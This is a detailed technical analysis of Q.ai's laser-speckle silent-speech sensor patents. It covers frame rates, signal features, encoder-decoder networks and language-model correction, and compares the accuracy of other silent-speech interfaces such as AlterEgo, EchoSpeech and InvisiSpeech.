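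The active mode's frame rate should be enough to capture articulation. People say about four or five syllables a second, and the lips typically stay closed for around a tenth of a second when they form a "p". The active mode would record 10 to 20 frames of that closure. The idle mode would record about two, so if the device switches to active mode only when the first word begins, it may miss much of the detail at the start of that word.

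At 100 to 200 frames a second, Q.ai's sensor is far too slow to reconstruct the sound of a voice. The vocal folds of a typical man vibrate about 100 times a second and those of a typical woman about 200 times. The resonances that distinguish one vowel from another range from a few hundred hertz to a few thousand. Wu and Haruyama put the minimum for recording human speech at 8,000 samples a second. Their system took 20,000 one-dimensional speckle images a second from the surface of a loudspeaker 2 metres away, and it clearly reproduced a man's voice counting from zero to nine. If Q.ai's device plays words aloud, software has to synthesise the voice from the words it has recognised.

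Vibrations above the limit appear in the signal as false, slower movements, much as a wheel in a film can seem to turn slowly backwards. A camera taking 100 frames a second records a 120 Hz vibration as a 20 Hz movement, which could be mistaken for articulation. The exposure of 1/4,000 of a second is much too short to blur the vibration away. When the wearer speaks aloud, the voice may therefore add interference that is absent from silent speech.

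The wake-up patent gives inconsistent frame rates. One claim specifies 100 to 200 frames a second, while another passage gives 60 to 140. The description of the image processing uses 500 frames a second as an example, which raises the highest measurable frequency to 250 Hz. That would capture the pitch of most adult voices, but not most of the sound that makes words intelligible.

The software described in the patent seems better suited to the higher frame rate. It cuts the signal into windows of 27 milliseconds and sorts the movements in each window by frequency, using a calculation on 16 points. A window contains about thirteen frames at 500 frames a second, but only about three at 100. The inventors may have used a fast camera in the laboratory and planned a slower one for the product. If so, the laboratory results might not apply to the product.

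Speckle can be measured at much higher rates. The system in *Learning to See Inside Opaque Liquid Containers using Speckle Vibrometry* reached 57,000 samples a second by reading only a few pixels from each of six small regions. Apple could in principle build a speckle sensor that also records the voice, if a wearable battery could power it.

### Earlier optical microphones

The use of speckle to pick up speech predates Q.ai. In 2009, Zeev Zalevsky of Bar-Ilan University in Israel and colleagues there and in Valencia published a way to do it from a distance. Laser Focus World's *Laser-Speckle Imaging* (2010) describes their equipment as a green laser and a defocused camera with a zoom lens or telescope. Software tracked how far the speckle moved from frame to frame and turned that movement into sound.

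The team recovered one person's speech from the back of the head at 30 metres and another's from the face at 100 metres, across a noisy construction site. They worked outdoors at midday in summer and did not remove noise from the recordings afterwards. In a separate laboratory test, they recovered speech from a person's forehead at 3 metres with an invisible infrared laser. The camera took 2,480 frames a second, so it could record vibrations up to 1,240 Hz. This range covers the pitch of the voice and part of the vowels, but misses most of the hiss in a sound like "s".

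These results are good evidence that speckle can reveal tiny movements of facial skin under difficult conditions. However, the people were speaking aloud, and the camera recorded the vibration of their voices, so the experiment doesn't show that speckle can identify silent words. The wake-up patent still clearly builds on Zalevsky's work. It lists 54 earlier US patents and applications, and Zalevsky is the first inventor named on twelve of them.

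Filming speckle is more sensitive than filming an object in ordinary light. *Hearing the Room Through the Shape of the Drum* (2026) explains that measuring movement in normal video depends on visible texture, while speckle comes from microscopic structure on the surface. A laser can also measure movement without taking pictures, and the Israeli startup VocalZoom tried to sell a microphone that worked this way.

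VocalZoom's sensor used self-mixing interferometry, the method in Apple's own patent. Light returning from the speaker's skin slightly changed the laser's power, and a light detector measured the change. A company representative told eeNews Europe, in *Israeli startup picks up clean sound optically*, that the sensor could detect vibrations up to 1.5 kilohertz from the cheeks, the neck and behind the ears, and stressed that it was not reading lips. Furness reports in *What does your skin say about you?* that the sensor worked from within a few feet and that software combined its signal with an ordinary microphone's. VocalZoom's chief executive, Tal Bakish, appears to be the Bakish whose laser microphone the US examiner cited against Q (Cue).

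VocalZoom was trying to solve the problem of speech in difficult surroundings, which Apple mentioned when it bought Q.ai. Bakish told Furness that his team had found the skin vibrated only with the speaker's own voice, not with background voices. But a sensor that measures these vibrations needs the person to speak aloud, so it would be little use for silent speech unless it also tracked the slower movements of the jaw and cheek.

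Apple's *Wearable Voice-Induced Vibration Or Silent Gesture Sensor* (2020) covers both spoken and silent commands. Apple first filed it provisionally in May 2019, more than two years before Q.ai's founders filed theirs. It describes an earbud, headphones, glasses and a headset. The headset has two sensors, one aimed near the jaw joint for silent commands and another aimed at the top of the head for spoken ones. Apple counts forming a word with the jaw and tongue without breathing out as a silent gesture.

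The European patent cites this application as background, so Q.ai's inventors knew about it. Apple's sensor measures movement along a single beam, and each extra point on the face needs another sensor. Q.ai's camera reads many spots at once and is well suited to detecting tilt. It can compare the skin above the mouth with the skin below it, which should help distinguish words that move the jaw in similar ways. A self-mixing sensor, however, has far less data to process and can easily be fast enough to pick up the voice.

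### Beards, sunlight and other obstacles

There is no known published test of Q.ai's sensor on people going about their day. The patents describe possible solutions to some of the likely problems, and experiments with other equipment give a little evidence about a few of them.

Turning the head should not matter much, because an earphone turns with it, but movement of the sensor relative to the cheek interferes with the measurement. In the example above, the skin tilted by 0.001 radians. An arm 5 cm long would tilt that much if its tip moved by a twentieth of a millimetre, and walking could easily shake it more than that. This would affect all the spots in much the same way, while a muscle moves some spots more than others, so software might be able to separate the two. In later filings, Q.ai describes filtering out movement caused by physical activity other than speech and mentions motion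 sensors that could help, but it does not say how well the filter works.

An earphone also sits slightly differently each time its owner puts it in. Maizels and colleagues propose calibrating the device by having the user say certain words aloud while a microphone records them, then using software to compare the sound with the optical signal. The device may then prompt the user to shift the sensing head. It can also select the spots that give the most useful signal. According to the patent, the system will be ready "within minutes or less", though a calibration that took minutes would be tiresome if it had to be repeated every day.

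The wake-up patent does not mention beards or make-up. A full beard would cover at least three of the six facial locations the patent lists: the chin, the middle of the jaw and the cheek below the mouth. Hair also produces speckle, but it moves in the wind and may not follow the skin beneath it. Zalevsky's team recovered speech from the back of a person's head, where there was presumably hair, but a loud voice shakes the whole skull, so this is weak evidence that a sensor could detect a slight tilt of the skin under a beard. Make-up is probably less of a problem because it forms a thin layer that moves with the face.

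Darker skin absorbs more light, especially visible light, so less comes back to the sensor. An infrared laser should therefore work more evenly across skin tones than the green one in the patent's daylight example. Holst Centre's *Speckle Sensing* lists sensitivity to skin tone and changing light among the weaknesses of existing health sensors and offers speckle as an alternative, but the centre develops the technique and has an interest in promoting it. According to the wake-up patent, the training data came from people of varying ages, genders and ethnicities, but without results for each group, readers cannot tell whether the device works equally well for all of them.

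In sunlight, the camera also picks up light that carries no information about the skin's movement. The patent proposes using a very short exposure to reduce this light, but that dims the sunlit skin and the laser spot equally, so it works only if the spot is much brighter than its surroundings. Zalevsky's outdoor tests show that a speckle camera can work at midday, but they used different equipment and a visible laser. The patent gives no equivalent exposure for infrared light, which is also plentiful in sunlight.

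A brighter laser would help with both sunlight and dark skin, but it would drain the battery faster. The idle mode and sending part of the work to a phone both save some power. In the European patent, Maizels and colleagues also describe a device with several light sources that switches on only those it needs. It isn't clear how many hours an earphone would last, since neither the camera's power consumption nor the laser's is public.

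Eye safety also limits the laser's brightness. People cannot see infrared light, so they do not blink or look away from it. Wu and Haruyama's experiment used a 50-milliwatt laser, which is far too powerful for a product worn near the eyes. An earphone aimed at the cheek would normally keep its beams away from the wearer's eyes, but a child might pick it up and look into it. The glasses version may include extra sensing heads that detect eye movement, so it would need even more care. The wake-up patent gives no laser power and does not discuss eye safety. Apple has dealt with a similar problem with Face ID, which projects infrared dots onto the user's face, though from much further away and usually for only a moment at a time. A silent-speech sensor might have to stay on for a whole conversation.

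## Turning skin movement into words

The image processing produces about half a dozen signals, one for each place on the face, and software turns them into words. In the wake-up patent, Maizels and colleagues use neural networks for this, which are programs containing many numbers that training adjusts until the output matches known examples. They describe two networks, one that picks an item from a fixed list and one that writes down whatever the wearer says.

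### Choosing from a list and transcribing freely

Picking from a fixed list, or closed vocabulary, is the easier task. The network assigns each item a probability, and the device picks the most probable one. If the list holds 50 commands, the network only has to distinguish each command from the other 49, and a designer can reword any that produce similar facial movements. The input can also be simple. *A Parallel Ultra-Low Power Silent Speech Interface* (2025) describes a neckband that measures the electrical activity of muscles. Its software divides the first 1.4 seconds of each recording into seven windows and combines the measurements from all seven into one description of the utterance. It doesn't need to find where one sound ends and the next begins.

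In free transcription, the wearer can say anything, and the network has to produce a sentence of unknown length. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁴⁰ strings of ten words, and although most are nonsense, there are still too many sentences to record in advance. The network therefore has to learn words or phonemes, the sounds that distinguish words, and recognise them in new combinations. This is difficult because words run together and the movement for each sound depends on its neighbours. For example, the lips are already rounded during the "s" in "soon", but not during the "s" in "seen".

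Gaddy and Klein (2020), in *Digital Voicing of Silent Speech*, used electrodes on one speaker's face and neck to turn mouthed words into synthetic speech. A listener who transcribed the speech got about 4% of the words wrong for dates and times built from a 67-word vocabulary, and 75% wrong for sentences from books.

Free transcription also needs far more data. Maizels and colleagues write that they gathered at least several thousand examples for the closed list and several thousand hours of recordings for transcription. Several thousand hours is a huge amount for this field. Among the main public datasets listed in *Silent Speech Interfaces in the Era of Large Language Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), Gaddy and Klein's has 18.6 hours, a Chinese one with 100 speakers has 55, and a large collection of lip-reading video has a little over 400.

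The patent is a continuation of an international application of 12 July 2022. A continuation may not add new material, so Q.ai should have had these recordings by then, in the year it was reportedly founded. A funded startup could collect three thousand hours by, for instance, recording 100 people for 30 hours each. But the patent doesn't give the number of people or the share of the recordings that was silent.

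A network can also appear to transcribe freely while largely choosing from a list. Makin, Moses and Chang (2020), in *Machine translation of cortical activity to text with an encoder–decoder framework*, decoded sentences word by word from electrodes on the brain, but tested the network only on 30 to 50 sentences that were also in its training data. Its mistakes were often phrases or whole sentences from that data. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *End-to-End Silent Speech Recognition with Acoustic Sensing*, used a phone that reads lips with inaudible sound, and tested it on sentences missing from the training data. This test is stricter, but the 54 sentences contained only 29 different words, so most of the words had already appeared in training.

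### The patent's pipeline, step by step

To train the network, the software first makes altered copies of recordings of known words, a step called data augmentation. Maizels and colleagues list five alterations: replacing random moments with zeros, removing random bands of frequencies, capping the peaks, adding noise, and speeding the signal up or slowing it down. The words stay the same, so the network learns not to rely on details that vary in daily use. Luo and colleagues changed only the speed, making ten versions of each recording at between half and twice the original speed, which cut their error rate by a quarter.

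Next, the software splits each signal into a slow part, *x*_low, and a fast part, *x*_high. The opening of the jaw should appear mainly in the slow part, and the sudden parting of the lips for a "p" mainly in the fast part. The software cuts both into windows 27 milliseconds long and starts a new window every 10 milliseconds, so neighbouring windows overlap. For a window of *n* measurements, it calculates five numbers:

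1. the average energy of the slow part, (1/*n*) Σ *x*_low[*i*]²
2. the average value of the slow part, (1/*n*) Σ *x*_low[*i*]
3. the average energy of the fast part, (1/*n*) Σ *x*_high[*i*]²
4. the average size of the fast part, ignoring its sign, (1/*n*) Σ |*x*_high[*i*]|
5. the zero-crossing rate, or how often the fast part changes sign

Nine more features come from a 16-point Fourier transform, which measures how much of the signal lies at each of nine frequencies from zero to half the sampling rate. The software then rescales all 14 features to an average of zero and a variance of one, so that no feature dominates just because its values are large. The network receives these 14 features for each of six places on the face, or 84 numbers every 10 milliseconds.

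These numbers go into an encoder, the half of the network that summarises the signal. Its first stage is convolution, in which small filters slide along the signal and respond wherever it has a particular shape. This stage also shortens the sequence. Three recurrent layers then process the sequence one step at a time, carrying a memory from each step to the next. Their units, long short-term memory cells, learn what to keep in that memory and what to drop. Each layer processes the sequence forwards and backwards, so it can use later movements to interpret earlier ones.

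For a closed list, one more layer turns the encoder's output into a probability for each item. For free transcription, a second recurrent network, the decoder, starts from the encoder's summary and produces the sentence one word or phoneme at a time. At each step, it receives the previous word, encoded as 150 numbers, so after "call my" it can favour "sister" over "mister" even if the cheek moved in much the same way for both.

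Training adjusts the network's internal numbers, *θ*, to achieve the following:

maximise Σ log *P*(*y*ᵢ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ᵢ₋₁; *θ*)

Here *x* is the signal from the face and *y*ᵢ is the *i*th word the person said. The network should give each correct word as high a probability as possible, given the signal and the correct words before it. If it gives the words "call my sister" probabilities of 0.8, 0.9 and 0.5, the probability of the whole sentence is their product, 0.36. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities and is easier to compute. Here the logarithms add up to about −1.02, and training pushes this sum towards zero.

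A known weakness of this objective is that the decoder always receives the correct previous words during training but receives its own guesses in use, so one mistake can lead to another. *Listen, Attend and Spell* (2015), a paper on ordinary speech recognition, uses the same objective and describes feeding the network its own guesses about 10% of the time during training as a partial remedy. The patent mentions no such remedy.

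### Why the numbers do not describe one device

Some of the patent's frame rates fit its 27-millisecond windows better than others. A fast laboratory camera would explain part of the mismatch, but the inventors may have taken the features from work on another kind of sensor. Gaddy and Klein used the same window length, 10-millisecond step and 14 features for muscle signals they measured 1,000 times a second.

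| Measurements per second | Where the figure comes from | Measurements in 27 ms | Highest frequency captured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Gaddy and Klein's muscle recordings | 27 | 500 Hz |
| 500 | The patent's image-processing example | About 13 | 250 Hz |
| 200 | The top of the patent's active mode | About 5 | 100 Hz |
| 120 | Inside another range in the patent, 60 to 140 | About 3 | 60 Hz |

A 16-point Fourier transform makes sense for a window of 27 measurements. At 120 frames a second, the window would hold only three, so the software would have to fill the other 13 points with zeros, and the nine results would contain no more information than the three measurements. The split into slow and fast parts has a similar problem. The patent doesn't say where to divide them, while Gaddy and Klein do so at 134 Hz. At 200 frames a second, the camera captures nothing reliable above 100 Hz, so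 a split at 134 Hz would leave the fast part almost empty.

The places on the face also match. Gaddy and Klein list eight electrode positions. Removing the two on the throat and under the chin leaves the patent's six examples in the same order, from the cheek above the mouth to the back of the cheek. The patent's order is supposed to reflect usefulness, but Q.ai's measurements would be unlikely to reproduce the numbering of someone else's electrodes, so the order is poor evidence that the company made such measurements. Gaddy and Klein also found that the mid-jaw seemed to contribute less than the cheek below the mouth, but the patent lists the mid-jaw before that part of the cheek. Optical sensors might give a different result, though.

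The encoder and decoder closely resemble the network that Makin and colleagues used for brain signals, including the three two-way layers and the 150 numbers for each word. However, the patent's model may use about a hundred convolution layers, which looks like a slip because Makin's network has a single convolution layer with 100 filters. Even if each layer only halved the length of the sequence, ten layers would reduce ten seconds of features to a single step.

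The patent lists neither paper among its references, but borrowing known methods is normal in a specification, and this patent's claims don't depend on a particular set of features. An engineer would have to correct several numbers before building exactly what is written. The text is good evidence that Q.ai knew of suitable methods in 2022, but it is a poor guide to the settings in its prototypes and a worse one to what Apple might use now.

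### Learning from the wearer's voice, words and conversations

A network trained on many people still has to adapt to each new face. Maizels and colleagues propose doing this while the wearer talks normally. A microphone records the voice, ordinary speech recognition turns it into text, and the text labels the movements that the optical sensor recorded at the same time. The software uses these labelled examples to adjust the network and to choose where to aim the laser beams. An hour of phone calls could provide up to an hour of labelled movement with no effort from the wearer.

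People move differently when they mouth words than when they speak aloud. Gaddy and Klein trained one version of their system on audible speech alone and tested it on mouthed dates and times. The listener got 89% of the words wrong. Removing the throat electrode, where the missing vibration of the vocal folds should matter most, reduced the errors to 65%. They reached the 4% result only after adding silent recordings to the training data. Xu and colleagues attribute part of the difference in movement to the lack of sound, since people who cannot hear themselves tend to articulate with less effort.

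Le, Li and colleagues (2026) obtained a more encouraging result in *Comparison of sEMG Encoding Accuracy Across Speech Modes*. They asked 24 people to say 50 sentences aloud, mouth them, and attempt them subvocally with the vocal tract closed. They estimated lip, jaw and tongue movements from the audible recordings, then tested how well those movements predicted the muscle signals in each condition. The predictions were nearly as good for mouthed speech as for speech aloud, and weaker but still better than chance for subvocal speech.

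This suggests that the basic link between movements and muscles also holds in silent speech. It doesn't show that a recogniser trained on audible speech would work on silent speech, because the researchers fitted a separate model for each condition. They also stretched and squeezed the silent recordings to match the timing of the audible ones, which removed a difference that a real device would have to handle.

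Audible speech is still worth collecting. When Gaddy and Klein removed 11 hours of speech recorded only aloud, the error rate on sentences from books, measured by automatic transcription, rose from 68% to 71.6%. When they removed the same amount from a mixture of silent and audible recordings, the error rate rose to 76%. Q.ai's calibration would therefore probably help, but less than the same amount of paired silent and audible speech.

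A device could collect such pairs by asking the wearer to say a sentence aloud and then mouth it. Gaddy and Klein matched the two versions with dynamic time warping, a method that stretches one recording until its movements line up with those of the other. This let them use the sound of the audible version as the training target for the silent one. The patent allows training data from both silent and audible speech. For someone who cannot speak aloud, Maizels and colleagues suggest starting from a network trained on people who can.

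Restricting the vocabulary also improves accuracy when two words move the skin in similar ways. The simplest calculation multiplies how well each word fits the signal by how often the wearer uses it. Suppose "town" and "down" fit equally well, but the wearer says "down" four times as often. The recogniser then gives "down" a probability of 80%. Choosing "down" will usually be right, but without other clues the recogniser will get "town" wrong every time.

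A word missing from the list can never appear in the output. That would be awkward for names, even with a very large list. *Myovox* (Madishetty, 2026) used a list of 34,546 words to transcribe muscle signals, and 12 of the 2,429 words in the test were not on it. A personal list would be much shorter and would have to grow as its owner talked about new things.

The conversation can also help the device choose between words. If a caller asks "tea or coffee?", the device can rule out "key" as the answer. Maizels and colleagues suggest running speech recognition on the other person's voice to get this context. Context would be less useful for an unprompted command. *Speech Transcription from Facial Skin Movements*, a 2023 application with the same description, seeks to patent systems that use personal training data, a dictionary of the user's own words, and the context of a conversation.

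### Mixing "justice", "practice" and "lattice"

During a phone call, the device may have to produce a word before it has enough context to identify it. In an example from the patent, a wearer silently says "justice", and the network assigns a probability of 50% to "justice", 30% to "practice" and 20% to "lattice". The device could send the most likely word, but Maizels and colleagues propose sending a mixture of all three and letting the listener decide after hearing the rest of the sentence.

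The device first synthesises each word as a sound wave and then stretches or compresses the waves to the same length. If "justice" lasts 0.50 seconds, "practice" 0.55 and "lattice" 0.45, the device might shorten the second by about 9% and lengthen the third by about 11%. It then adds the three waves, *j*, *p* and *l*, in proportion to their probabilities:

mixture(*t*) = 0.5 *j*(*t*) + 0.3 *p*(*t*) + 0.2 *l*(*t*)

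If the waves have values of 0.6, −0.2 and 0.1 at a given instant, the mixture has a value of 0.30 − 0.06 + 0.02, or 0.26.

The result exaggerates the differences between the probabilities, because the energy of a sound depends on the square of its amplitude. If the original words are equally loud, their energies in the mix are in the ratio 25 : 9 : 4, so "justice" has about 66% of the combined energy, "practice" 24% and "lattice" 11%. Even so, "practice" is only about 4 decibels quieter than "justice" and would be clearly audible.

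A listener would probably hear something like three people with the same voice talking at once. The words share an ending, so the last syllable might be fairly clear if the stretching lined it up. The beginnings, which distinguish the words, would overlap. Uniform stretching doesn't align the sounds within each word, so the "l" of "lattice" might still be audible after the vowel of "justice" had begun.

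The method is more promising when only one consonant is uncertain. Maizels and colleagues also describe mixing just the "t" and "d" when the device cannot distinguish "town" from "down". People usually hear an ambiguous consonant as one sound or the other, depending partly on the surrounding words. After "we drove into", a listener might hear "town" without noticing anything odd.

The patent reports no listening test, and no published test of this method is known. Researchers could easily run one by playing some listeners the mixture and others the single most likely word, each within a full sentence, and counting how many words each group got right. In the "justice" example, the single best guess should be correct half the time, provided the network's probabilities are accurate. Listeners can also use context to correct a word that is clear but wrong, so the mixture would have to outperform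 the best guess with those corrections included.

Mixing is also hard to reconcile with the patent's own network for free transcription. That network processes the signal both forwards and backwards and produces text only after it has the final summary. It therefore has to wait for the end of the sentence, which is the delay mixing is supposed to avoid. The closed-list network could work one word at a time if something else marked where each word ended. Otherwise Q.ai would need a network that uses only past signal, and such networks usually make more mistakes.

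### Language models that rank or rewrite

The 2022 design includes a language model, a program that estimates how likely a sequence of words is. Newer systems use much larger language models and tend to replace the recurrent layers with a Conformer, which combines convolution with attention, a mechanism that lets the network relate any moment in a recording to any other. Many also replace the word-by-word decoder with connectionist temporal classification (CTC), in which the network labels each brief slice of the signal with a sound or a blank, and the software merges repeated labels and deletes the blanks.

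Luo and colleagues found that a word-by-word decoder beat CTC, and attributed this to the language patterns it had learned. But with only 54 sentences to learn, a decoder can do well by memorising them. A large language model can supply language patterns learned from far more text.

*Myovox* shows how such a system works. Madishetty used recordings from 31 electrodes on the face of one person speaking aloud. Two Conformers estimate the sounds, and the software averages their estimates and lists candidate sentences. A seven-billion-parameter language model then ranks them. The full system reduced the word error rate from 26% with a single Conformer to 18.5%, and averaging accounted for about a third of the improvement.

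Further ranking did not help. Madishetty argues that the muscle signal sets the limit, because the networks still got about 21% of the sounds wrong and a ranker cannot restore words missing from the list of candidates. But this explains only some of the errors. Choosing the best candidate every time, using the correct answers that a real ranker doesn't have, would have given an error rate of 9.3%. About half the remaining errors therefore occurred because the ranker didn't choose the best candidate.

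Xu and colleagues credit language models with an even larger improvement on Gaddy and Klein's recordings, where the error rate for silent speech fell from 28.8% to 12.2%. But the system, MONA LISA, also learned to match muscle signals with audio and trained on additional speech recordings, so the language model accounts for only part of the improvement. Other researchers feed muscle signals directly into a language model, which generates the sentence.

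A system of this kind can write a fluent sentence that the user never formed. Xu and colleagues call this over-correction and warn that it can happen when the signal is poor. A small decoder can do it too, as when one of the networks that Makin and colleagues trained turned "those musicians harmonize marvelously" into "the spinach was a famous singer".

Madishetty cites research on brain signals recorded while people typed. Adding a language model to the decoder reduced the word error rate from 55% to 39%, but increased the share of wrong characters from 28% to 31%.

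A model that only ranks candidates is safer than one that rewrites them, because every candidate has some support in the signal. But it can still prefer a common phrase to the right one. If someone mouths "I can't come on Monday" and the final "t" of "can't" barely moves the cheek, the language model does little to prevent a mistake, because "I can come on Monday" is just as fluent. That mistake changes only one word in five, but it reverses the meaning, and the reader has less reason to suspect an error than if the sentence were garbled.

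For written messages, the device could show the text and wait for approval. Maizels and colleagues also suggest playing the synthetic speech through the earphone so the wearer can check it. But in a live call, the other person might hear any mistake at the same moment.

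## How accurately silent speech can be recognised

By early December 2026, neither Apple nor Q.ai appeared to have published a word error rate or a user study for Q.ai's system, or to have demonstrated it in public. Privacy Guides quotes the startup's promise of "private answers to silent questions", but nobody outside the company can check how often the device would misrecognise a question.

Other silent-speech systems give some idea of what is plausible. Many recognise more than 90% of what their users mouth, but most of these figures come from tests on short lists of commands, and the users had often supplied training data themselves.

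### Why 92% can mean two different things

Suppose one device recognises 92% of silent commands, such as "lights off", from a list of 20, and another gets 92% of the words right in free dictation. The first fails about once in 12 commands, and the user sees the lights are still on and tries again. The second makes about four mistakes in a 50-word message, which the user has to find and correct. If its mistakes are independent, it gets a ten-word sentence entirely right only 43% of the time (0.92¹⁰).

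The second device is also doing a much harder job. Random guessing would get 5% of the commands right but hardly any of the dictated words. One way to allow for this is to calculate how much information each choice conveys, in bits:

*B* = log₂ *N* + *P* log₂ *P* + (1 − *P*) log₂[(1 − *P*) / (*N* − 1)]

Here *N* is the number of choices and *P* is the probability that the device picks the right one. At 92% accuracy, each of the 20 commands conveys 3.6 bits, while each word from a vocabulary of 10,000 conveys 11.8 bits. The formula treats all choices as equally likely, but words in real sentences are more predictable, so 11.8 bits is too high. The difference is still large, and a dictated sentence contains many words.

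*TongueBoard* (Li, Wu and Starner, 2019) used this measure for a sensor plate that fits inside the mouth. The system identified 97.1% of choices correctly from a list of 17, which gives 3.78 bits of information per choice. This is only slightly more than a system would give with 92% accuracy on a list of 20.

Accuracy also depends on the test conditions. A recogniser usually works best for people whose recordings were in its training data, especially if the sensor stays on between training and testing. Xu and colleagues warn that wearable sensors can give badly misaligned signals when they shift by less than a millimetre between sessions. Results also tend to be worse when people walk or speak subvocally. In an offline test, researchers can mark where each word begins and ends, but a live device has to detect the words itself and ignore other facial movements.

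The choice of statistic can also make a system look more accurate than it is. In *Unvoiced*, Srivastava, Khanna and colleagues (2024) used earphones to track the jaw movements of 19 people and reported a word error rate below 9% for more than 90% of phrases. This leaves out the worst phrases, so the overall error rate could be well above 9%. They also reported that users completed more than 94% of their tasks, which may be the more useful figure for a voice assistant, because a language model can often work out what someone wants from an imperfect transcript.

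### Short lists of commands

MIT's 2018 AlterEgo headset used electrodes to detect subvocal speech and headphones to send replies through the bones of the face. In one experiment, according to an MIT announcement, people silently reported an opponent's chess moves and received the computer's suggested responses. In another, ten people each spent about 15 minutes adapting the headset to their own signals, then used it for arithmetic. It recognised about 92% of the words correctly from a vocabulary of about 20.

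Cornell's EchoSpeech (2023) is closer to Q.ai's approach because it tracks skin movement without touching the cheek. Small speakers on a pair of glasses send inaudible sound towards the face, and microphones pick up the echoes, which change as the skin moves. Twelve people mouthed commands from a list of 31, and the word error rate was 4.5%. Xu and colleagues say it uses 73.3 milliwatts of power.

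Microsoft's QuietSync tracks the jaw with a motion sensor near the ear and detects weak muscle activity with electrodes. Both kinds of sensor fit into headphones and glasses. In *Whispering Wearables* (Srivastava, Winters and colleagues, 2024), QuietSync recognised 12 commands from nine people with 94.2% accuracy. The result is mildly encouraging for the version of Q.ai's glasses that adds electrodes.

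*Soft Active EMG Interface for Machine Learning-Enabled Silent Speech Recognition* (Kurotaki, Yamakoshi and colleagues, 2026) describes a soft electrode that the user wears on a fingertip and holds against the skin around the lips only when giving a command. The system recognised 97.2% of words from a list of 30, averaged over three people.

That average may be too high. One person recorded each word 60 times and the other two only 30 times, so the researchers added slightly altered copies to bring those two up to 60. According to the paper, the test used a fifth of the data and had 12 samples per word for each person. A fifth of 30 recordings is only six, so the other six samples were probably altered copies. If the originals of those copies were in the training data, the test was too easy for two of the three people.

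A single model trained on all three people's recordings scored 92.1%. Because the model had already trained on each person, the result doesn't show how well the electrode would work for a fourth person, though Kurotaki and colleagues call it robust generalisation. In a live test, a user made a small drone take off, move forward, turn and land with four of the words, but the researchers do not report how many live commands failed.

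In November 2026, ETH Zurich announced InvisiSpeech, a small clip for a back tooth that measures vibrations while the wearer silently forms words. News.at's *Neues Gerät soll Zungenbewegungen in KI-Befehle verwandeln* (2026) reports that in first tests with 15 people it recognised 50 fixed English commands with about 90% accuracy, and that it also worked in background noise. Borja's *3D-printed molar clip turns silent mouth movements into AI prompts* (2026) gives the accuracy as 91.54% and notes that the system uses Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser. The system still has difficulty with long sentences and when the wearer is walking.

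Accounts differ on whether InvisiSpeech wearers have to move their lips. According to News.at, the tongue forms the words and the lips stay still. Kardoudi (2026), in *Tiny tooth clip lets you talk to AI without saying a word*, describes the words as mouthed. If the lips do stay still, the result applies to speech that an onlooker could not see. But the sensor sits right beside the tongue, so a sensor outside the cheek might not work as well.

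| System | Sensor | People | Vocabulary | Accuracy | Bits per choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterEgo (2018) | Electrodes on the face | 10 | About 20 words | 92% | 3.6 |
| EchoSpeech (2023) | Sound echoes, from glasses | 12 | 31 commands | 95.5% | 4.5 |
| QuietSync (2024) | Motion sensor and electrodes | 9 | 12 commands | 94.2% | 3.1 |
| Fingertip electrode (2026) | Electrode held to the lips | 3 | 30 words | 97.2% | 4.6 |
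| InvisiSpeech (2026) | Vibration sensor on a tooth | 15 | 50 commands | 91.5% | 4.8 |

The last column applies the formula above to each result, treating EchoSpeech's 4.5% word error rate as 95.5% accuracy. InvisiSpeech has the lowest accuracy in the table but conveys the most information per command because its command list is the longest. The differences between the top three systems are too small to mean much, because so few people took part and the tests differed so much.

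### Free dictation

Far fewer systems can transcribe whatever the user wants to say. Xu and colleagues treat a word error rate of 15% as the threshold for practical use. They say MONA LISA, the system that reached 12.2% on Gaddy and Klein's muscle recordings, was the first to get below it using electrodes on the skin. The threshold is a fairly generous rule of thumb. At 15%, if errors are independent, only about one in five ten-word sentences has no mistakes.

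MONA LISA's result also comes from recordings of a single speaker. For sensors worn outside the body, the results Xu and colleagues collect don't support their conclusion that silent speech recognition is now as accurate as the best ordinary speech recognition. Ordinary recognisers get only a few per cent of words wrong in clear speech, even with speakers who weren't in their training data.

In *Silent speech with ultrasound*, Casecnikovs, Abdullin and colleagues (2026) come closer to a system that works for new users. Their company, Aleph, films the tongue with an ultrasound probe held under the chin. They report a word error rate of 15.6% across different speakers with an open vocabulary, compared with 83.8% for the closest earlier system they found. Friends who had never used the system could start using it immediately, provided they had American accents.

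It isn't clear whether the 15.6% error rate is for silent speech. The team describes its speakers as silent, but the 50 hours of recordings came from people reading stories aloud, which let the researchers check the words against the sound. They had noticed that the tongue moves similarly in silent and audible speech, and expected the model to work on both. They don't say whether people were silent in the recordings used to measure the error rate. Gaddy and Klein's muscle-reading system did very badly on silent speech when they trained it only on audible speech, so the error rate for silent speech could be much higher. Ultrasound may be less affected, since it shows the position of the tongue directly.

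Aleph's error rate fell from 102% with 15,000 training examples to 15.6% with 50,000. The team also improved the model and the software that corrects its output, so the extra data may not explain the whole improvement. But the several thousand hours of data mentioned in Q.ai's patent could be a considerable advantage if more data helps this much and much of Q.ai's data is silent speech.

Systems that need no contact with the face have also done well on sentences. In the results that Xu and colleagues collected, a radar system called mSilent had a word error rate of 9.5% on a set of 1,000 sentences. Lip-reading programs had rates between about 9% and 20% on a standard collection of video clips. But those clips show people giving talks aloud, usually trying to make an audience understand them. People mouthing a private message on a train would probably move their lips less.

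### Lasers compared with other sensors

Sensors that follow speech well tend to be unpleasant to wear. *Sensing technologies for silent speech interfaces*, a review of sensors on, in and away from the body, attributes signal quality, robustness and comfort to how close the sensor is, how steadily it stays coupled to the body, and how invasive it is.

| Sensor | Contact with the face | Result on sentences | Practical drawback |
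|---|---|---|---|
| Laser speckle on the cheek | None | None known | Needs a clear view of the skin |
| Muscle electrodes | Electrodes on the skin | 12.2% of words wrong, one speaker | Electrodes shift and can be uncomfortable |
| Radar | None | 9.5% wrong, 1,000 sentences | Picks up other movements |
| Ultrasound of the tongue | Probe and gel under the chin | 15.6% wrong, possibly not silent | Probe is too bulky for daily wear |
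| Camera facing the mouth | None | About 9–20% wrong, speech aloud | Needs light and a view of the lips |

Electrodes can detect silent speech earlier than optical sensors can because, according to Xu and colleagues, a muscle's electrical activity begins about 60 milliseconds before the movement it causes. But *Silent Speech Recognition with Wearable Magnetometers* (Dash, Kittle and colleagues, 2025) lists three remaining obstacles for electrode systems: they carry over poorly to new users, the contact between sensor and skin is unreliable, and the devices are hard to wear comfortably. Dash and colleagues measured the muscles' magnetic fields instead. Xu and colleagues report that this method was 86.5% accurate on 12 commands, well below QuietSync's result for a list of the same length.

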